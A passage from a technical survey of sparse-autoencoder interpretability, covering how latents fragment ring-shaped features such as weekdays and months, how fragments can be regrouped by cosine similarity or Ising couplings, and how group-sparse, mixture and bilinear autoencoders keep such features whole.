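They also looked directly for crowding, since thousands of latents on one low-dimensional manifold would have to point in almost the same directions as their neighbours. Few latents in the Gemma autoencoders did. Some of these autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, the neighbours never fired in over 250 million tokens. An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had a larger share of near-identical directions, though these may be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage. So far there is no sign in language models of the extreme crowding that occurred in the simulation.

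### The phases of an edge

ICA splits image features in a related way. The phases of one edge pattern form a circle in a plane, as the weekdays do, but ICA returns separate filters for different phases and does not group them.

ICA and SAEs split a feature differently, though. ICA has no more filters than the data have dimensions, so it has only about two for the plane of each edge pattern. Because their outputs can be negative, both filters respond at most phases. This is close to what Bhalla and colleagues call capture. An SAE has many more latents than its input has dimensions, so it can have a separate latent for each range of phases.

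If a grating moves by an eighth of its wavelength at each step, the same two ICA filters can represent every position. An SAE with eight latents around the circle, only one of which can fire at a time, would switch to a new latent at every step. If several could fire at once, the representation would be more like the one Chen, Paiton and Olshausen describe for edges, in which a few neighbouring elements together approximate an edge.

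Independent subspace analysis had to find which filters belonged together, but it already had about the right number of filters. Recovering whole features from a sparse autoencoder also requires dealing with redundant latents, either by grouping the fragments after training or by training groups from the start, as Dalili and Mahdavi's method does.

### Are local detectors good enough?

Fragments may be good units of explanation. Bhalla and colleagues point out that brains seem to use similar codes. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, and together the cells indicate where the animal is. Neurons in the primary visual cortex likewise each respond to part of the range of edge orientations. No single cell represents the whole variable, yet neuroscientists have learned a great deal by studying what individual cells respond to.

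Some of the fragments in language models also make sense by themselves. "Tuesday" is an ordinary concept, and a latent for each day would describe the seven separate clusters that Gupta and colleagues found at least as well as a ring would. Years also don't need a latent each, since ten for the final digit and ten for the decade could identify any year in a century. Gurnee and colleagues accept local features as a valid description of character counts too.

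The defence is weaker for values without natural boundaries. Temperature, for example, has no obvious point where a latent for warm should stop and one for hot should begin. Bhalla and colleagues compared different autoencoders and found that individual latents matched poorly, both in their directions and in their activity on random text, but that the codes matched well on the points of a particular manifold. The overall geometry seems to be a property of the language model, while the boundaries between latents depend partly on the autoencoder.

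Local detectors also make it harder to see how values relate to each other. Separate descriptions of seven weekday latents don't show that Sunday is next to Monday, and strengthening one latent may push an activation off the curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single latents often works badly, but they did not test that explanation.

Shattering is easier to defend than dilution because a latent has a clear meaning when it is the only one that fires on a particular stretch of a manifold. In a diluted representation, many latents fire on overlapping stretches, and describing one of them doesn't explain why the others are also active.

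## Can the fragments be regrouped after training?

Rebuilding the weekday ring from a trained autoencoder requires deciding which of its tens of thousands of latents belong to the ring. Two latents may belong together if they point in similar directions, or if they fire together unusually often or unusually rarely. Researchers who grouped ICA outputs could use only the outputs' statistics. Both kinds of evidence are available for autoencoder latents, but published results conflict on how useful the directions are.

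### Clustering by direction

Engels and colleagues found their calendar rings by comparing directions. They expected the sparsity penalty to make the autoencoder spread many latents around a ring, each close in direction to its neighbours. Their method has five steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of the latents.
2. Link latents whose similarity is above a threshold, and treat each connected set as a cluster.
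3. Run the autoencoder on many activations, set every latent outside the cluster to zero and decode the rest. Skip activations on which no latent in the cluster fires.
4. Find the principal components of these partial reconstructions and project the points onto pairs of components.
5. Look at the resulting plots, or score them with the separability and mixture indices.

Latents on opposite sides of a ring point in opposite directions, but they still join the same cluster if a chain of neighbours links them. When N latents sit evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of cos(360°/N), which is 0.87 for twelve latents, 0.62 for seven, 0.5 for six and 0 for four. With a threshold of 0.5, seven latents on a flat ring, one for each day of the week, would form a single cluster, while four would stay unlinked. The method therefore works only if the autoencoder has split the feature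 into enough latents.

Engels and colleagues first tried regrouping on artificial data. Each point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes, and the autoencoder had 64 latents. The latents that still fired after training lined up almost exactly with one plane or the other, and clustering separated them perfectly. This was an easy case, because no point combined the two circles and the researchers set the number of clusters to two.

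### The calendar clusters and the rest

For GPT-2, they took an existing autoencoder with about 25,000 latents and grouped the latents by spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into a chosen number of groups with few strong links between them. They chose 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500 by eye. The weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century stood out as rings.

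Engels and colleagues then scored every cluster by averaging each index over up to four planes (principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on) and multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. The weekdays came 9th of 1,000, the months 28th and the years 15th. If the scores were random, three given clusters would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 times, so the indices do detect something about these rings. The exact ranks mean less, because they depend on how the indices are combined. When they instead used the better of a cluster's positions on two separate lists, one for each index, the ranks were 8, 105 and 12. Averaging over planes may also lower a clean ring's score, since the ring is visible in only one or two of them.

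Eight clusters scored higher than the weekday cluster, but their meanings were less obvious. In two of the top-ranked clusters, labelled "such" and "B", the position of a point seemed to depend partly on the next token. The researchers suggest this might reflect the model's predictions about what comes next.

Mistral 7B was harder to analyse because its autoencoder had 65,536 latents, too many for spectral clustering to handle easily. Instead, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours and dropped links with a similarity below 0.5. This gave roughly 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected about 2,000. They found the weekdays and months again, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January, but no other "obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features". The weekday cluster still appeared after moderate changes to the threshold, though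 a very low threshold merged all the latents into one cluster and a very high one put each latent in its own.

They considered several explanations for finding so little, including weak clustering. To improve the clustering, they proposed replacing the cosine similarity of two latents with their Jaccard similarity whenever the Jaccard similarity is higher. The Jaccard similarity is the number of inputs on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. This change would link perpendicular latents that fire together, but not those that never do.

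### ICA first, groups second

Independent subspace analysis has a similar shortcut. Szabó and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the analysis can be done by running ordinary ICA and then sorting its components into groups. Cardoso had noted this possibility in 1998. In earlier experiments, programs that searched for whole subspaces were no more efficient than this shortcut and sometimes gave worse results.

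On whitened data, ICA looks for the rotation that gives its outputs the smallest total entropy, where the entropy H measures how unpredictable an output is. Let u₁ to u_d be the coordinates of one true group. The theorem requires that

H(w₁u₁ + … + w_d·u_d) ≥ w₁²·H(u₁) + … + w_d²·H(u_d)

for all weights whose squares add up to 1. In other words, blending the coordinates of a group must never produce an output more predictable than their weighted average. Blending coordinates from different groups can't do so either, because the groups are independent. The true coordinates, in some order, are then among ICA's best solutions, and only the sorting remains.

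Groups with a spherical density, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer assumed for image filters, satisfy the condition with equality because every axis through the group has the same entropy. For groups of two, a density unchanged by a 90-degree rotation is enough. The groups may differ in size.

A ring of twelve equally common months has this 90-degree symmetry, but a ring of seven weekdays lacks it and also violates the inequality. The theorem concerns continuous quantities, so assume a little noise blurs the points. The cosine coordinate of the weekdays takes four values and the sine coordinate takes seven, so the cosine has lower entropy. An axis 25.7 degrees from the cosine axis also passes through a corner of the heptagon, so it has the same entropy as the cosine. The inequality requires that entropy to be at least 81% of the cosine's plus 19% of the sine's, which is higher. Choosing other perpendicular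 axes in the plane doesn't help. ICA might still keep the weekday plane separate in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Sorting the components into groups is also a problem, because there are more than 10³²⁹ ways to divide 256 components into 64 groups of four, too many for any program to try. *Beyond Independent Components* (Bach and Jordan, 2003) links components into trees instead. If the links form several separate trees, each tree is a cluster whose components depend on one another but not on those in other clusters.

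Bach and Jordan's *Tree-dependent Component Analysis*, a companion paper posted online in 2013, explains how to fit a single tree. The program estimates the mutual information between every pair of components and picks the tree whose links have the largest total. It then adjusts the components to reduce the dependence that the tree leaves out,

I(s₁, …, s_m) − Σ I(s_u, s_v)

where the sum runs over the linked pairs, and repeats both steps. Four filters that all depend on each other form six pairs, but three links are enough to show that they belong together.

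*Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information* (2004) also begins with the mutual information between pairs, but repeatedly merges the closest pair of clusters. This produces a hierarchy, so the number of groups need not be fixed in advance. In recordings of the heartbeats of a pregnant woman and her foetus, each heart should have contributed at least three dependent outputs, but only two were clear for the mother. The paper attributes this to ICA itself, and grouping can't recover a component that ICA failed to separate.

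### Why angles don't help after whitening

None of these methods compares the directions of the components. If both the sources and the data are white, the mixing matrix A satisfies AAᵀ = I, so its columns are all at right angles. Any two filters therefore have a cosine similarity of exactly 0, whether or not they belong to the same group. Ordinary correlation can't identify the groups either, because whitening has removed it from every pair.

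The remaining dependence is subtler and can appear as covariance between squared outputs. This covariance is 0 for independent components, 2/3 for two outputs in the sparse spherical group used earlier as an example, and −1/2 for a uniform ring of constant strength, scaled so that each coordinate has variance one. A value clearly above or below 0 shows that two components belong together. Mutual information detects both cases.

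A sparse autoencoder has more latents than its input has dimensions, so its decoder directions can't all be perpendicular. The angles between them can therefore help identify which latents belong to the same group. How informative these angles are depends on how the autoencoder has divided the feature.

### Couplings between latents

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by their activity, using the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets made of many tiny parts that each point up or down. Here, sᵢ is +1 if latent i fires on an input and −1 if it doesn't. The probability of a whole pattern of activity is proportional to

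exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ + Σ hᵢ·sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be on or off together, and negative if one tends to be off when the other is on.

With only two latents, the coupling is

J = ¼·log( P(both)·P(neither) / (P(only first)·P(only second)) )

The table applies this to two latents that each fire on 10% of inputs.

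| Inputs on which both fire | Correlation | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| 1% (independent) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | −0.10 | −0.63 |

The last row shows that correlation can hardly distinguish rare latents that fire together less often than chance from rare latents that fire independently. Even if the two latents never fired together, their correlation would be only −0.11, and for latents that fire on 1% of inputs it would be −0.01.

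When there are many latents, the coupling between two of them measures the dependence that remains once we know which of the others fired. Latents for "goalkeeper" and "penalty" may often fire in the same passages simply because both concern football. If a third latent fires on text about football, the coupling between the first two can be close to zero.

Computing exact probabilities would mean summing over every possible pattern, and 512 latents have 2⁵¹² of them. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit the couplings by predicting the state of each latent from all the others. They then look for communities of latents using the absolute size of the couplings, so a strong negative coupling links two latents as much as a strong positive one. Finally, they check that a few principal components account for most of the variation in each community.

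The signs of the couplings indicate how the autoencoder has represented a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues expect mostly positive couplings under capture, negative ones under shattering, where the latents fire separately, and a mixture under dilution. However, a mixture isn't conclusive evidence of dilution. For example, four non-negative latents can represent a ring compactly, with one at each end of two perpendicular axes. Latents at opposite ends of an axis never fire together, so two of the six couplings are negative.

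### Five measures on nine latents

To compare ways of grouping latents, Bhalla and colleagues took three manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B (colours, weekdays and temperatures) and used labelled examples to choose the top three latents for each. They then computed the similarity of every pair of these nine latents in five ways:

- the cosine similarity of their decoder directions
- the probability that one fires given that the other does (conditional co-activation)
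- the correlation between their strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often they fire together with how often they would by chance
- the Ising coupling

A good measure should give high values within each set of three and low values between sets. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the sets most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that when latents fire, rather than their directions, determines whether they belong to the same manifold.

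They also applied the couplings to a whole autoencoder with 32,768 latents, without labels. Temperature, colours and political bias emerged as separate communities. A manifold they hadn't been looking for also emerged as a community, and it represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. They present this last result mainly as a way to generate hypotheses.

### Why did cosine similarity find the calendar?

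The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Bhalla and colleagues asked whether all three latents in a set are similar to one another, whereas Engels and colleagues needed only a chain of similar neighbours. Suppose twelve latents are evenly spaced around a ring. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.87, so clustering finds the whole ring, but latents a quarter of the way round from each other have a similarity of 0.

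The choice of latents may have made this worse. In their tests of capture, Bhalla and colleagues picked latents one at a time, each time taking whichever explained the most remaining variance. If they used the same rule here, it would have favoured latents that point in very different directions, because on a ring the latent that adds most to the first is roughly perpendicular to it.

The calendar features may also be unusually easy to find by direction. The weekday points in GPT-2 form something like a cone, which brings all seven days' directions closer together. If each day's direction is 45 degrees from the cone's axis, neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.81 instead of 0.62.

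The table shows what each measure should give for different pairs of latents.

| Pair of latents | Cosine similarity | Ising coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring stretches of a finely divided ring, one firing at a time | High | Negative |
| Opposite sides of the same ring | Negative | Negative |
| Two perpendicular latents that together cover a plane | Near 0 | Positive |
| Two unrelated features | Near 0 | Near 0 |

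Cosine clustering works in the first case, and chains of neighbours extend it to the second. It can't separate the third case from the fourth, so a search based on it is biased towards finely divided features and will miss compact ones. This may be one reason Engels and colleagues found so few multidimensional features. Their success therefore doesn't show that direction is a reliable guide to grouping in general, nor does the failure on nine latents show that it is useless.

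Conditional co-activation has the opposite weakness. It is zero for two latents that cover different stretches of a ring and never fire together, and nearly zero for unrelated rare latents, so it barely distinguishes the two cases. Its success in the comparison suggests that the chosen latents overlapped, which fits the finding that these autoencoders dilute manifolds.

### Rare latents, shared latents and shared topics

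There is little evidence for any of these measures. Bhalla and colleagues compared nine within-set pairs with 27 between-set pairs, all from manifolds they already knew, and their conclusion depends on how clearly the sets stand out in a plot. Engels and colleagues had three known rings. Neither result shows what share of a model's multidimensional features a search would find.

Negative couplings are also hard to estimate for rare latents. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together about once in 100 million tokens, with a 37% chance of never doing so, so even that much text isn't enough to distinguish them from two latents that exclude each other. A latent for a single weekday could easily be this rare.

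Some latents serve several features. Clustering usually puts each latent in one group, so a shared latent is either left out of one feature's group or causes two features to be merged. Bhalla and colleagues say such latents muddle the co-activation signal, and they call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution".

Features that often appear in the same text cause a related problem, because their latents fire together even though they represent different things. Ising couplings correct for this only if other latents represent the shared topic. Otherwise the latents remain dependent, much as a shared contrast factor makes otherwise unrelated image filters dependent.

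The computation required grows with the number of pairs of latents, and an autoencoder with 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs. Cosine similarities need only the decoder, but activity statistics also need large amounts of text. Checking the clusters is also slow. For Mistral, each plot took up to 20 minutes of computing, or up to about 670 hours for 2,000 clusters, and a person then had to inspect the plots.

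Even a correct group of latents may give a distorted picture of the feature. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents for weekdays and for colours and compared several ways of plotting each manifold. Projecting the original activations onto the subspace spanned by the three decoder directions reproduced the manifold's shape better than the other methods, including decoding the latents' own strengths. A few latents can therefore identify the subspace quite well even when their strengths don't accurately record an activation's position within it.

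## How do group-sparse autoencoders keep a feature in one piece?

A group-sparse autoencoder assigns its latents to groups before training and limits the number of active groups, not the number of active latents. It can therefore represent a weekday using both coordinates of the weekday plane while activating only one group. Grouping latents after training can only combine the pieces that training has produced.

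Group sparsity is older than its use on language models. Yuan and Lin proposed a penalty on groups of variables for regression in 2006, and Theodosis and colleagues analysed the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders in 2021. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) connect this work to independent subspace analysis and apply it to the activations of vision models.

### The sum of group norms

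An L1 autoencoder adds up the strengths of all its latents. The group version adds up the norms of the groups:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ ‖z_g‖

Here z_g lists the strengths of the latents in group g, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose two latents fire with strengths 3 and 4. They add √(3² + 4²) = 5 to the sum if they are in the same group, and 3 + 4 = 7 if they are in separate groups.

The square root makes the penalty depend on how the latents are grouped. Without it, latents of strength 3 and 4 would add 9 + 16 = 25 whether or not they shared a group. With it, a latent adds less to the penalty when another latent in its group is already active. If one latent has strength 3, raising a second latent in the same group from 0 to 0.1 increases the norm by only 0.0017. In a separate group, the second latent would add the full 0.1. The penalty therefore favours codes with few active groups but allows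 many active latents within each group.

The group penalty removes the incentive for splitting that Dalili and Mahdavi found in the L1 penalty. If two latents with perpendicular decoder directions of length 1 form a group, every point on a ring of radius 1 has a penalty of 1. An extra latent outside the group can't reduce this, because if the group contributes a vector u and the extra latent a vector v, the penalty is ‖u‖ + ‖v‖, which is never less than ‖u + v‖.

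However, the penalty doesn't favour keeping the ring together either. It would also be 1 on every day if seven groups each had a latent pointing at one weekday. Something else has to favour a single group, such as a limit on the number of groups, since a ring that occupies one group instead of seven leaves six for other features.

### The same penalty from independent subspace analysis

In independent subspace analysis, the sum of group norms came from assuming a density that falls exponentially with the norm. For groups of two outputs with variance one, that density was proportional to exp(−√3·‖s_g‖). We can make the same assumption about the latents of an autoencoder. Suppose that an activation is x = Dz plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, leaving out the bias. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code z given x is proportional to

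exp( −‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ² ) · exp( −√3·Σ ‖z_g‖ )

Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by 2σ² shows that the most probable code minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + 2√3·σ²·Σ ‖z_g‖

This is the loss of the group-sparse autoencoder with λ = 2√3·σ², so the penalty should be heavier when the activations are noisier. Fel and colleagues note the same link between an exponential density and the group penalty.

For comparison, independent subspace analysis with this density minimises the following for each whitened patch x:

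−log|det V| + √3·Σ ‖s_g‖, where s = Vx

Independent subspace analysis uses the same penalty, but there the penalty affects only which filters the method learns. Its filter matrix V is square and invertible, so each patch determines the filter outputs exactly and there is no reconstruction error. The determinant term prevents the method from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the filters.

A group-sparse autoencoder usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, so its matrix D isn't square and has no determinant. Infinitely many codes produce the same activation, so the penalty helps choose both the code for each activation and the decoder directions. The reconstruction error stops the code from shrinking to zero, but training still has to limit the length of the decoder directions, as in an L1 autoencoder.

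Unlike independent subspace analysis, a group-sparse autoencoder isn't trained by maximum likelihood. When there are more latents than activation dimensions, the likelihood of an activation is an average over all the codes that could have produced it, and the autoencoder uses only one.

### Switching off whole groups

To see how the penalty produces exact zeros, take a single group whose decoder directions are perpendicular and have length one. Let u be the part of the activation in the group's subspace, written in the group's coordinates. We want the code z that minimises

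‖u − z‖² + λ‖z‖

For any given length, the best z points in the same direction as u, so only its length is left to choose. That length is ‖u‖ − λ/2, or zero if this is negative. Writing θ for λ/2, the solution is

z = max(1 − θ/‖u‖, 0)·u

This operation, called the group soft-threshold, multiplies all the coordinates of a group by the same factor, so it shortens the vector without changing its direction. The table compares it with thresholding each latent separately, using a threshold of 1 in both cases.

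| Strengths before | Separate thresholds | Group threshold |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (2, 3) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| (0.9, 4) | (0, 3) | (0.68, 3.02) |
| (0.8, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0.09, 0.09) |
| (0.6, 0.7) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the second row, separate thresholds move the angle from 77 to 90 degrees. On a ring of weekdays, that could shift a point a quarter of the way to the next day. The group threshold makes the feature look weaker than it is but doesn't change the day.

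The formula is exact only for a group on its own. When several groups overlap, finding the best code requires repeatedly correcting the reconstruction and thresholding. An autoencoder applies the threshold once, after a learned linear map.

The alternative is to keep the k groups with the largest norms and set the others to zero, as TopK does with single latents. Suppose one group has strengths (3, 4) and another has (4.5, 0). An ordinary TopK autoencoder with two active latents would keep the 4.5 and the 4 but lose the 3 from the first group. Selecting the group with the largest norm keeps both coordinates of (3, 4), because its norm of 5 is larger than 4.5. Group selection also avoids shrinkage, since it leaves the strengths in the chosen groups unchanged.

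### A prior that counts groups

The exponential density makes large norms unlikely, and this is what causes the shrinkage. Fel and colleagues start from a different assumption, which separates whether a feature is present from which value it has. Each group is inactive with probability 1 − p. If it is active, its coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume V. An inactive group contributes log(1 − p) to the logarithm of the prior, and an active one contributes log p − log V. With the same Gaussian noise as before, the most probable code then minimises

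‖x − Dz‖² + κ·(number of active groups)

where κ = 2σ²·log( V·(1 − p)/p ). Once a group is active, its position inside the ball has no effect on the penalty.

For example, suppose a group of two latents is active on 1% of inputs, with a ball of radius 2 and noise of σ = 0.1. The volume is the area of a disc, 12.6, and κ is about 0.143. If the group's directions are perpendicular unit vectors and don't overlap with those of other groups, activating it reduces the squared error by the square of its norm, so it is worth activating when its norm exceeds √0.143 ≈ 0.38. With three latents, κ rises to about 0.162. Fel and colleagues interpret this increase to mean that a feature gets additional dimensions only if they improve the reconstruction enough.

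The exact value of κ is less meaningful than the form of the penalty. The calculation compares the probability of an inactive group with the probability density of an active one, which depends on the units of the coordinates. This matters little in practice, because the designs that count groups fix the number of active groups directly and don't calculate κ.

Finding the best set of groups is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Every practical autoencoder has to approximate it.

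### Three block-sparse designs and SASA

Fel and colleagues build three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers. Dalili and Mahdavi's Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) is similar to the simplest one. All four methods reconstruct an activation by adding the contributions of the active groups.

| Design | Encoder | Selection of groups | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Separate linear map | k largest norms | None |
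| Grassmannian | Decoder run in reverse | k largest norms | None |
| Group Lasso | Separate linear map | Learned threshold for each group | Sum of group norms |
| SASA | Separate linear map | k largest norms | Rank penalty on each group |

The Vanilla design learns its encoder and decoder separately. It limits the total size of each group's decoder directions, because otherwise the scale of the codes could drift and distort the selection. With one latent per group, it becomes a TopK autoencoder that allows negative strengths and ranks latents by absolute value.

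The Grassmannian design takes its name from the mathematical space whose points are subspaces of a given dimension. It keeps the decoder directions within each group perpendicular and of length one. If the columns of D_g are the directions of group g, the code is

z_g = γ·D_gᵀx

where γ is a single learned number that corrects the overall scale. Each group's contribution is therefore γ times the projection of the activation onto the group's subspace. Gradient steps gradually pull the directions out of perpendicular, so training restores them every 20 steps.

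Perpendicular directions also make the norm of a code equal to the length of the vector that the group adds to the reconstruction. This need not be true in the Vanilla design. If two decoder directions of equal length are 30 degrees apart, the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same norm, but the first adds a vector almost four times as long as the second. Selecting groups by norm can then favor a group that adds little to the reconstruction.

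The Group Lasso design uses the group soft-threshold. Fel and colleagues apply its penalty only while the average number of active groups is above a target, because adjusting λ alone gave them less control over sparsity. All three designs add a loss term that trains the next-strongest groups to reconstruct what the selected groups missed. Without a term like this, groups that are never selected would get no training signal.

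SASA selects groups in the same way as the Vanilla design, and its rank penalty encourages each group to use no more dimensions than it needs. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this objective favours keeping a feature in one group in an idealised case, where each activation contains a single feature, the feature's values are spread evenly over a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere, and only one group may be active. If the groups are large enough and the rank penalty isn't too strong, every optimal solution sends almost all of the feature's values to the same group, and that group's subspace is exactly the feature's. This is because even a short arc of a circle extends in both dimensions of its plane. If two groups shared the circle, both would need to cover the plane, and the objective would penalise both.

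The proof doesn't cover activations that contain several features. For those, Dalili and Mahdavi cite an older result about a slower, step-by-step procedure called block orthogonal matching pursuit. If the correct dictionary is already known and the directions in each group are perpendicular, this procedure finds the right k groups whenever

k < ½·(1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest dot product between unit vectors from two different groups. Their SASA for GPT-2 allows 20 active groups, so μ would have to be below 0.026. But it has 24,576 decoder directions in 768 dimensions, and a standard bound on how evenly directions can spread out puts μ at 0.035 or more. The guarantee therefore can't apply to a dictionary of this size. It is a worst-case guarantee, so the selection could still be right on most activations, but that is a question for experiments.

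### Why the axes inside a group are arbitrary

If we rotate the decoder directions of a group within their subspace and rotate the code to match, the group contributes the same vector. In symbols, for any rotation Q,

D_g·z_g = (D_g·Qᵀ)·(Q·z_g)

Rotating a group's axes doesn't change the norm of its code, so neither the penalty nor the selection depends on which axes the group uses. Fel and colleagues conclude that a group's penalty can depend only on its norm, because a rotation can turn one vector into another exactly when they have the same length. As in independent subspace analysis, training can at best identify the subspace, and an individual latent in a group has no meaning of its own.

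The four designs don't apply a ReLU to each latent because that would limit the directions a group can represent. If a group has two perpendicular latents and neither can be negative, the group can reach only a quarter of its plane. In general, non-negative combinations of a few directions fill a cone. The result would also depend on how the axes are oriented. The code (3, 4) passes through a ReLU unchanged, but after a quarter turn it becomes (−4, 3), which the ReLU reduces to (0, 3). Engels and colleagues observed that when two ReLU latents span an irreducible feature, both must fire to reconstruct it. Such a pair can represent a feature that stays inside a wedge, but not a ring around zero.

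Allowing negative strengths also has a disadvantage. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues stored pairs of unrelated features in opposite directions. A ReLU autoencoder can give each feature in such a pair its own latent. A latent that can be negative could represent both features, one with positive values and the other with negative values. We could then tell from their shared norm that one of the two is present, but we would need the position to tell which.

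### Reading presence and position

An ordinary latent has one value for each input, while a group has a norm and a position. Fel and colleagues interpret the norm as they would an ordinary latent's value, as a measure of how strongly the feature is present. For an image model, they can colour each patch of a picture by the norm to show where the feature occurs.

For the position, they collect the vectors that the group contributes on all the inputs where it is active, find the principal components of these vectors, and describe each contribution by its coordinates along them. This replaces the arbitrary axes from training with axes ordered by how much the feature varies along them. For images, they display the first three coordinates as amounts of red, green and blue, so patches with similar colours have similar positions.

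Principal components don't always determine a unique set of axes. If the weekdays form a ring and are equally common, their positions vary equally in every direction of the ring's plane, so any two perpendicular axes in that plane work equally well. This doesn't matter if we read only relative positions, such as the order of the days or the angle between them.

Models of complex cells discard the position, but for a feature like the weekday it is usually the more interesting part.

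### Several groups or one region?

Other methods use units with several dimensions but make different assumptions about how these units combine. SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026, is the closest to the designs above. As Fel and colleagues describe it, SMixAE divides its hidden units among many small networks called experts. Each expert passes its inputs through a leaky ReLU, which scales negative values down instead of setting them to zero, and then compresses the result to a few coordinates. SMixAE keeps the experts with the largest norms and sums their outputs.

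An activation is still a sum of several parts, but each part's coordinates are no longer a linear function of the activation. SMixAE also selects experts across a whole batch, so some activations can use more experts than others. Fel and colleagues regard the rectifier and the batch-wide selection as departures from group sparsity, and think SMixAE would do better without them.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from a mixture of factor analysers. A factor analyser describes a cloud of points by a centre, a few directions in which the points vary, and some noise in each coordinate. To produce an activation, the mixture picks one component c and computes

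x = μ_c + W_c·z + noise

where μ_c is the centre, the columns of W_c are the directions, and z is Gaussian. Its parameters are those that make the observed activations most probable, summed over the components that could have produced them.

The mixture assigns each activation to one region, whereas a group-sparse autoencoder represents it as a sum of several features. Suppose a network has 100 features and any four can occur together. A group-sparse autoencoder needs 100 groups, but a mixture with a separate component for every combination of four would need about 3.9 million components.

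The mixture can assign an activation partly to several components, but the weights must add up to 1 because each is the probability that its component was the source. Suppose an activation is the sum of a weekday vector and a colour vector in perpendicular planes, and the mixture has one component for each plane, both centred on zero. With equal weights, the mixture reconstructs half of the weekday vector plus half of the colour vector.

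This is a disadvantage only if activations are sums. Where tokens form separate clusters, the mixture describes them more naturally because each component has its own centre, whereas every group's subspace in a group-sparse autoencoder passes through the same point. Fel and colleagues assume that activations are sums of points on manifolds, but they treat this as a hypothesis.

### Reconstructing products instead of activations

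Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, change what the autoencoder reconstructs. Their target is the table X of all products of two entries of the activation. Each latent multiplies two projections of the activation,

f_j = (l_j·x)(r_j·x)

and the decoder reuses the same vectors, adding f_j·l_j·r_jᵀ to the reconstructed table. An activation with 768 entries gives 589,824 products, but training never has to compute the whole table, because the squared error equals

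Σᵢⱼ fᵢ·fⱼ·(lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ) − 2·Σⱼ fⱼ² + ‖x‖⁴

This needs only the latents and the dot products between their vectors.

The sparsity penalty doesn't use groups. For each latent, it compares the sum of the absolute strengths over a batch of n inputs with the norm of the same list:

(‖f‖₁/‖f‖ − 1) / (√n − 1)

A latent with strengths 3, 4, 0 and 0 on four inputs scores (7/5 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.4. The score is 0 for a latent that fires on only one input and 1 for a latent that fires equally on all four. Doubling every strength leaves the score unchanged, so the penalty doesn't cause shrinkage.

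Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, develop this into composite latents, which are weighted sums of squared projections:

z = c₁(w₁·x)² + c₂(w₂·x)² + …

The autoencoder learns which projections to combine. If a latent has two perpendicular unit directions and both weights equal 1, z is the squared norm of the two projections, which the energy model of complex cells also computes. This latent responds equally to every point on a ring in its plane, which is why Dooms and colleagues say a circle needs a single composite latent with two directions.

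That latent identifies the plane but doesn't record the position. At angle θ on a ring of radius 1, the products of the two coordinates are

cos²θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ), cos θ·sin θ = ½·sin 2θ, sin²θ = ½(1 − cos 2θ)

The latent equals 1 at every angle, so by itself it can reconstruct only the constant parts. Other latents would have to supply cos 2θ and sin 2θ. To see the manifold, Dooms and colleagues project the original activations onto the directions that the latent uses.

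Doubling the angle also maps opposite points to the same point. If the months form a ring centred on zero, a latent that uses only their plane responds the same way to January and July. More generally, an activation x and its negative −x give the same table of products. Dooms and colleagues consider this an advantage when a network uses both signs of a direction for one concept, because an ordinary autoencoder would need two latents for it.

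Products also complicate the idea that an activation is a sum of features. If x = a + b, its table of products contains the products within a and within b, and also every product of an entry of a with an entry of b. Four active features make six pairs of features with such cross products. Bilinear autoencoders therefore assume that the table is a sparse sum of simple patterns, which doesn't follow from the activation being a sparse sum of features.

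## How are the groups chosen?

Most group-sparse autoencoders have groups of equal size that share no latents, and researchers fix the number and size of the groups before training. Independent subspace analysis groups image filters in the same way. Features are unlikely to fit these groups exactly, because they differ in dimension and two features may use some of the same directions.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of groups that are too small by training SASA on the synthetic activations they had used to study splitting, each of which is the sum of four features. With groups of 16 latents, a 12-dimensional feature occupied one group, and the autoencoder explained 97.8% of the variance in the feature's subspace. With groups of eight latents, the feature occupied two groups, and the share fell to 84.1%. Only four groups could be active at a time, so features that needed two groups probably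 left too few for the others. Groups that are too large waste latents, and their spare dimensions may encode something unrelated.

*Negative Results on Group SAEs*, by Joshua Engels, describes further problems that he, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann met when they tried to build an autoencoder that would find circular features directly. Most features may not belong in any group, and some latents may belong in several. For example, the weekdays form a ring in two dimensions but also vary along others, so it is unclear whether a latent for Monday should belong to one group or more.

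### Overlapping neighbourhoods

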